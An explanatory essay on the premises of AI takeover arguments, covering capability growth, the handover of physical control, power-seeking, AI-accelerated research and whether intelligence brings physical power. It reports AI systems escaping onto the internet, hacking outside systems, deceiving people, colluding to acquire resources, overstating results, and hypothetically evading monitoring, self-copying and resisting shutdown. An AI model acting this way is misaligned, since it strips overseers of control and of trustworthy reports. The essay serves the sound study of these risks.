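# The premises of AI takeover arguments: growing capability and the handover of physical control

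## What are the steps in the argument that AI could take over?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes, and people cannot win it back. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised such concerns early in the history of computing. Experts still disagree sharply about the idea. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, some researchers find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first.

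Takeover is one way people could be disempowered, meaning that they lose the ability to steer their common future. Disempowerment can also happen slowly, and it need not involve anyone's death. The usual comparison is with chimpanzees, which still exist but live where and how humans decide, even though no single person or government rules the world.

### The chain in plain words

The argument that AI could take over has six steps, and each can fail separately:

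1. AI becomes superhuman in the abilities that matter.
2. Such ability brings power over the physical world.
3. People hand AI systems physical control.
4. People do not understand the systems well enough to know how they will act.
5. Some of the systems are misaligned and seek power.
6. The control that these systems hold, or can gain, is enough to win power and keep it.

A system is superhuman at a task if it clearly beats the best people at it. This isn't always dangerous, as pocket calculators show by being superhuman at arithmetic. The takeover argument concerns abilities that bring influence in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military or business strategy. A superintelligence, which would be superhuman at nearly all tasks, would have all of these abilities, but a system with only some of them could also be dangerous.

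People who argue that intelligence leads to power often point out that human intelligence, rather than strength, made chimpanzees dependent on humans and not the reverse. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the comparison suggestive but not conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

Physical control is the ability to move matter or switch equipment through machines. A model has physical control if it can open a circuit breaker itself, but not if it only advises an engineer which one to open. A handover is a decision by people to let an AI system exercise control that a person held before.

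The step about understanding reflects how developers build modern AI. They choose a model's size, its training process and the measure of success, and out comes a system whose inner workings remain largely opaque to them. Bridge builders can use known physics to predict how a bridge will behave in a storm; AI developers mostly have to run experiments and see. Better tools for looking inside models would help, but Carlsmith suspects that the basic difficulty would persist, because an agent much more sophisticated than its makers may consider options that never occur to them. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools without approval at each one.)

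A misaligned system has aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This misalignment was harmless, but the takeover argument requires a capable system that pursues an unintended aim by gathering power.

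Even then people might notice and switch the system off. Carlsmith thinks such correction could well be enough to avert catastrophe, which is why winning and keeping control is a separate step. The difficulty of this step depends partly on how much control people have handed over. A system that already runs factories and power lines has less left to seize than one that starts from a chat window, so it could take over with less superhuman abilities.

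### Where published versions put the handover

Carlsmith, writing at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues from six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a rough probability. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in these ways and cause roughly a trillion dollars or more in damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently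 disempowers nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This last premise is a value judgment and has no counterpart among the six steps described earlier in this section.

Carlsmith covers the handover with a single word, "deploy". A system counts as deployed once it leaves the laboratory for a position of real-world influence, even if it exerts that influence through people who follow its instructions. The premise would therefore hold for a model that only gives advice, even if nobody ever connects it to a machine. Carlsmith later discusses automated factories, weapons, vehicles and electrical grids as one of eleven factors that affect whether a power-seeking system succeeds.

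People would not fly if engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, and Carlsmith accepts that similar caution could keep people from deploying AI that might seek power. He uses a thought experiment to argue that they might deploy it anyway. Scientists engineer chimpanzees that are cleverer than any human and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, people would find it very hard not to use them, even knowing that the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance, and anyone who refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it. The example is persuasive about why people would use such systems. It is weaker evidence that they would hand over physical control, such as the running of a factory, because a vaccine design is only advice.

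*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites a related version by the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) alongside Carlsmith's. Dung's argument covers the period up to 2100 and has four substantive premises. The first is that people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity. The second is that if they can build it, somebody will, because the incentives are strong and coordination is hard. The third is that some of this AI will be misaligned, and the fourth is that such misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so serves a wide range of goals. The conclusion that AI will disempower humanity then follows almost by definition, since Dung calls a system capable of something only if it would succeed if it tried.

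That definition of "capable" combines three things: the ability itself, its conversion into physical power, and the final victory. Dung does mention the handover as a reason to expect capable AI. People might voluntarily give AI systems resources and control over critical infrastructure, and Dung points to calls for giving them access to military equipment. But the argument does not make the handover a separate premise.

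| Step | Carlsmith | Dung |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes superhuman where it matters | Stated as a premise | Part of "capable" |
| Ability brings physical power | Implied by the choice of abilities | Part of "capable" |
| People hand over physical control | Implied by "deploy" | Explicit, as a supporting reason |
| People do not understand the systems | A reason why alignment is hard | A reason why alignment is hard |
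| Some systems are misaligned and seek power | Stated, over two premises | Stated, over two premises |
| Their control is enough to win and keep | Stated as a premise | Part of "capable" |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also maps Carlsmith's premises onto a separate set of claims. One of these, a precondition, is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that can tell training from use could behave well in every test and differently afterward, so good test results would not make up for a lack of understanding.

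Bengio and colleagues come closest to treating the handover as a separate condition. On their account, AI systems escape human control only if they have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The third condition requires people to place the systems where they either have the access to do harm or can get it. A system might get it by breaking into machines that nobody gave it.

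### Why would an AI system seek power?

The standard reason to expect AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. The researchers Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed it. A system cannot fetch coffee, make paperclips or cure a disease once it is switched off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to stay on. Money, computing power and information are also useful for most goals, even if the system doesn't value them for their own sake. OpenAI saw a rudimentary form of this when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The players learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps, although the company rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Carlsmith stresses that not all misalignment leads to power-seeking. A system running an electrical grid might fail to supply one of its two towns during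 certain storms. That could do serious harm, but the system would not be hacking into extra computers or resisting removal, and people could fix it.

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this tells us much about what AI systems will do. Money helps with many human goals too, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others and about the law. A takeover argument has to show that many systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Several researchers have looked for mathematical proof. One of the best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), shows that most reward functions, the rules that score an agent's behavior in training, favor keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that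 keeping options open is very different from seizing the world, and that a result about most possible reward functions reveals little about the ones human designers would pick. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defense. It calls a goal convergent if an agent whose final goals were drawn at random would more likely than not pursue it. Power is convergent in several senses, but it is often impossible to tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. This limits what the theory can predict, except about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents that concern takeover arguments.

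Most of what follows assumes the premise, although it remains open to doubt and Carlsmith lists it among the places where the argument's concepts are most likely to mislead. If a capable system did seek power, much would depend on what people had already put under its control, and there is more direct evidence about that than about the motives of future machines.

### Active and passive loss of control

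Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues call it active when AI systems undermine human control, and passive when people stop exercising control because they rely on AI for decisions or other important functions. An active case might begin when a system disables its monitoring and copies itself to servers its owners do not know about. A passive case might begin when a company's managers approve whatever the planning software proposes, until nobody on the staff can plan without it.

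A takeover is active loss of control on the largest scale. Passive loss does not require any system to seek power, so Thorstad's objection does not apply to it. Across a whole society, passive loss would amount to gradual disempowerment. The handover of physical control accounts for most of the loss in a passive case, whereas in an active case it determines how much control the system starts with.

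### What to ask of a handover

An AI reported to "run" a piece of equipment could pose almost any degree of danger, depending partly on what it can move, who can veto it, and whether the handover can be reversed. These questions overlap with the features Bengio and colleagues use to describe a deployment: how critical the surrounding processes are, through what channels the system can affect the world, and which actions it is permitted to take. A customer service chatbot scores low on all of these. A system that can rent and configure cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that the chatbot lacks.

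An AI system connected to the electrical grid might be able to move a few switches in one substation, or cut the supply to a whole country. A human in the loop might have to approve an action before the system carries it out, a supervisor might be able to step in only afterward, or nobody might have a veto. Even an operator with formal authority to veto an action may have little practical ability to do so, for example if she has two seconds to object to an instruction she doesn't understand.

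A handover is revocable if people can undo it in time and without unacceptable losses. For the grid, this depends on whether the operator still employs people who can run it by hand, and on how long the blackout would last while they took over. A revocable handover can become irrevocable without any new decision to hand over control, as skills fade and owners scrap the manual controls. The AI system's own behavior also matters. The faulty grid controller in Carlsmith's example does nothing to prevent its own removal, but a power-seeking one would have reason to make people more dependent on it.

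### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Much of the software that controls machines is narrow, built for one job such as steering a drone to a target or balancing a power grid. General-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini handle many kinds of task. Takeover arguments mostly concern these models and the agents that developers build on them, because a system needs a fairly broad picture of the world to understand how power would serve its aims. Carlsmith judged in 2021 that self-driving cars lacked such a picture. They planned routes and predicted traffic, but had no model of what would happen if somebody tried to turn them off.

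The handover of control to a narrow system is weak evidence that people will hand the same control to a general-purpose model. Engineers can test a grid controller against a fairly well-defined range of conditions, but a general-purpose model has such varied uses that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, no test before release can anticipate every failure. Specialized tools are also often better at their job. Carlsmith's example is that a phone's flashlight is worse than a good flashlight. But people carry the phone anyway because one device is more convenient than five, and a factory owner may likewise prefer robots that can switch to a new product without being replaced.

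Handovers to narrow systems still matter to the argument because they leave behind motors, valves and weapons that software can operate. A power-seeking system could use this automated infrastructure much more easily than infrastructure that depends on human workers. For example, if an army lets narrow software fly its drones, a general-purpose model that gained access to the controls could fly them too, even though the army never gave it control. Several specialized systems can also act like one general agent if they are well coordinated.

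## Is AI becoming superhuman?

The claim that AI is becoming superhuman combines three claims. The first is that AI already clearly beats the best people at some tasks. The second is that it will eventually beat them at nearly all tasks, which would make it a superintelligence. The third is that the final stage, from AI that does research about as well as people to AI that does it far better, will take months or a few years rather than decades.

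A takeover argument doesn't need all three, since a system could be dangerous without being a superintelligence. Speed matters mainly because people need time to notice a problem and correct it.

### Mathematics

Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997 and the best Go players since 2016. In 2026 AI also solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

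A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies, in every dimension, two other central conjectures of analysis. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean.

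These results leave little doubt that AI is superhuman at some of the hardest intellectual work, although people still had a part in it. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both problems were also unusually well specified, unlike most problems in business, politics or war. Mathematicians had written down exactly what was to be proved, and a computer could check whether a proof worked.

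### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of AI's progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times. Agents usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

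P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, P is 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter than h. With b = 1, it is a quarter of h, since 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. The people METR pays to do the tasks are new to each one, like a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who already knew the project would be quicker. Agents are also inconsistent even on METR's own tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original set. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a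 third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The table below adds METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
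| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. METR estimates that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

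The confidence intervals widen toward the bottom of the table because few of the tasks were hard enough for the best models to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the rest are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

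The trend has held up well to checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less stable, since a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a separate benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months and a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling times from the two benchmarks are fairly close, but their horizons for the same model differ threefold.

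### What the trend would imply

If a horizon h doubles every d days, it reaches a length H after d × log2(H/h) days, where log2(H/h) is the number of doublings from h to H. For a model to have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a working month, or about 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow about 14-fold from its February 2026 length of 12 hours. That is 3.8 doublings, which at 131 days each would take 498 days, until June 2027. The date would be January 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, and February 2028 with one of 196 days.

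The starting point matters about as much. The wait is 175 days if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, and 652 days if it was 5.3 hours. Requiring 80% reliability adds two doublings, or 262 days, if b = 1.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same and that a tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty at any starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that the second assumption fails for part of the range. Tasks of 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' time horizons passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the faster growth since 2023 may be due to how little difficulty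 increases in that range rather than to faster improvement in the models.

Forecasters who relied on the trend have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. By early March, she thought her prediction was much too conservative.

The largest assumption is that METR's tasks resemble the work that matters. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. This is some evidence that AI will become superhuman at nearly all tasks, since a field that starts a hundred times lower is only about seven doublings behind. But METR can mostly measure only those fields in which somebody can score the answer.

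### Well-specified and open-ended work

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and so makes successful behavior more likely. The method works best when a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to show, as in choosing a research direction.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting on the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse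 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 46% of those they were given in October without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff probably hand over tasks they think an agent can manage, so the success rate across all research work may be lower.

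Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such records with forecasts based on METR's trend. At 80% success, the forecasts imply horizons for the same models that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasts convert one benchmark score into another, some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, hasn't published comparable data. Even so, a 33-fold error is about five doublings, or nearly two years at 131 days per doubling.

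If AI's skill at open-ended work improves at the same pace as its skill at well-specified work, the lag between them would be a modest delay. If it improves more slowly, the gap will widen, and AI could be superhuman at mathematics for many years while remaining mediocre at strategy. The takeover argument would then depend on which dangerous abilities are well specified. Hacking is largely well specified, because a computer can check whether an attempt gained access. A plan to gain and hold political power may take years to succeed, and nobody can practice it thousands of times.

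### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is a special case because AI that gets better at it can help build its successors. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusual access to check how far this had gone. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

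The main published figure on the pace of AI progress comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change.

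Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Another explanation is also plausible. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress had already roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. Agents were too weak then to be credited with the speed-up. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so its doubling in late 2025 may be the same gain arriving later. In that case, progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further.

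METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models show that progress is faster, but not why.

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

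AI fell short of human researchers in two experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions on which human researchers had unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

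This evidence fits with METR's if AI speeds up research by doing the engineering while people still supply most of the ideas. In a July note, METR (2026) estimates how much engineering alone could contribute in a case where researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI multiplies their output of code by eight. They would then be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive under a standard economic formula. If AI helps less with the code that matters most, the figure drops to between 2.3 and 2.7.

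In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the speed of AI progress to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If better methods alone explain why the overall pace has doubled, they must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Since researchers then use up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra settles on a speed-up of very roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

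The estimates of 10 and 2.8 are far apart, but both could be right, because the July note counts only help with coding and the models have improved since. If they are not both right, AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or research may need less labor than Cotra's model implies.

### Would research by AI keep accelerating?

I. J. Good, one of the first to raise concerns about takeover, suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the modern version of this idea, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than people.

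Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 a doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks. If research has several essential parts and AI speeds up only some of them, the others will limit overall progress. For example, writing code a thousand times faster does little to help a researcher who is waiting for an experiment to finish. Materials and energy could also limit progress. Finally, better inputs may not bring proportionate gains in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

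AI progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns to research, because AI that gets better at research also does more of it. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of its research speed takes c times as much work as the one before. The AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes c/2 times as long, and progress accelerates if c stays below 2. If c is 1.5 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7. If c is 3, they take 12, 18 and 27 months.

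Limited computing power makes the condition stricter. If experiments matter as much as labor and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the labor produces only about 1.4 times as much research, so c has to be below 1.4 for progress to accelerate.

On this measure, the chip industry's diminishing returns were mild. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and 2014, so an 18-fold rise in researchers means each doubling took around 14% more work than the last (a c of 1.14). But transistor counts don't measure intelligence, and Thorstad's point about linear gains is harder to answer. If a doubling of transistors or of software efficiency adds only a small, fixed amount of ability, it may come nowhere near doubling the speed at which AI does research.

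Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the evidence from Anthropic to test each link in the feedback loop. Modest gains in benchmark scores seem to have greatly increased useful research labor, which makes that link stronger than he had thought. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power holding it back, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Shortages could still appear later, and some new methods may be discoverable only with larger training runs. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but far from inevitable.

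Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But the extrapolation is based on about a year of data from one company, and it depends on AI taking over the parts of research where Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues saw it fail. Even OpenAI, which is optimistic about its own products, is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

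Thorstad's case is strongest against the most dramatic forecasts. It does less to show that AI will stay safe, because a takeover might not require intelligence far beyond the human level. AI that was moderately better than people at the right tasks could be dangerous if it ran as many thousands of fast copies, even if progress then slowed.

### Are there ceilings near human level?

Some tasks may leave little room to outperform people. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, because perfect play is easy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suspect that some of the abilities people fear in AI have similar limits, because much of what happens in the world depends on chance that no amount of intelligence can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting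 geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI's ability at ordinary persuasion does not seem to be capped at the level of skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated such experiments, pointing out that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation is weak evidence that AI could talk someone into serious self-harm or treason. The study therefore does not refute their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but a takeover may not depend on that kind of persuasion. A system could gain a lot of influence by persuading people to do things that seem to be in their interest, such as giving it more responsibility.

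Covert persuasion has worked much less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. This is reassuring about chatbots that quietly nudge the public, but it doesn't show whether AI is better than people at covert persuasion, since a human might also have achieved very little.

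The best human forecasters were still ahead of AI in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute used its test ForecastBench to compare models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models were improving steadily, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to struggle to get well past the best human teams, so a clear lead over such teams would be needed to refute them, not just a match.

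### Which abilities would be dangerous?

Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could help an AI system escape human control, including working autonomously on long plans, deceiving and persuading people, recognizing when it is being tested, hacking, copying itself and developing AI. None of these requires skill with robots, where AI is much further behind. The abilities are most dangerous together. A system that is brilliant at hacking but can't follow a plan for more than an hour may do a great deal of damage, though it will struggle to keep what it gains.

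In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were getting better at operating autonomously. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A gold-medal score in a mathematics contest for school students was among the most impressive AI results.

Much of that picture is now out of date. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, beaten professionals at persuasion and probably begun to accelerate its own development. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses four cases in which Claude models hacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

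The same cases show how uneven the abilities are. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A system that planned to behave well in tests and badly in the real world would have to be better at telling the two apart. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases.

The February judgment that current systems could not yet escape control has lasted longer than the evidence behind it. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, at least for automated research. But Anthropic has released stronger models since, and at the pace of progress METR measured, a judgment about July's models goes out of date quickly.

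## Would superhuman thinking bring power over the physical world?

A system could be the world's best mathematician and hacker and still be unable to move physical objects. The next step in the takeover argument is that superhuman thinking would bring power over the physical world too, even for a system that started with only an internet connection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the boldest version of this claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that intelligence gave humans control of the planet, and that a far better mind would take control in ways nobody can foresee. A general in 1800 could not have guessed that a later army would destroy a city by splitting atoms, because nobody knew the physics yet. On this view, the fact that people today can't describe how a superintelligence would win is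 little reason to think it wouldn't.

Their most striking example comes from biology. Timothy B. Lee's review of the book in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, quotes their estimate of how long a superintelligence would need to master DNA and design new life forms: "our best wild guess is that it wouldn't take a week". A tree is already a self-replicating factory that turns air into wood, so they think a system that understood biochemistry deeply enough could grow factories of its own.

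They also compare the contest to chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can predict that she will lose without knowing which moves will beat her. Chess ratings can be used to calculate the expected result. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, which is 91% for a lead of 400 points and 99% for a lead of 800. But the formula works because ratings summarize many earlier games under the same rules, and there is no such record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

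*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites what AI systems did in the year after the book came out. Anthropic found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state. Agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and later broke into other companies' systems. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the AI targeted and deceived people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This is good evidence that capable systems find ways to act that their developers didn't plan for, but in these cases they acted through computers and people, not through laboratories or factories.

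### Is the world like a chessboard?

Lee expects rapid progress in AI and agrees with the book that developers can't reliably give AI systems the aims they want. He thinks the "weakest link" is the claim that a superhuman system would become powerful enough to kill everyone.

He points out that chess is an unusual contest because both players see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for a program to calculate many moves ahead. Generals don't know where all the enemy's troops are, and they usually have to change their plans after the first battle. Chess players also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI system that wanted to take over would start without territory, an army or factories, and would face governments and companies that have them and want to keep them.

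Lee points to the Second World War, when Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing made discoveries that helped the Allies win. Power stayed with Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who could mobilize the resources to enrich uranium and intercept messages. The example shows that brilliance alone doesn't bring power. It is weaker evidence about an AI system that seeks power, because these scientists weren't trying to overthrow anyone and were only somewhat cleverer than the politicians.

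Go has the same limits as chess. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that AI doesn't stop at human level, and note that within a year AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. But a Go program can play millions of practice games against itself in a few days, and nobody can practice building a chip factory that way without an extremely accurate simulation of one.

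Kaveh (2026) is a physicist and science fiction writer who has always assumed that machines could surpass people. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, he complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. He thinks these scenarios depict the world as a computer that a clever enough system can hack. Software can copy itself in minutes, but hauling the materials for a machine civilization across the globe takes a long time however good the plan is.

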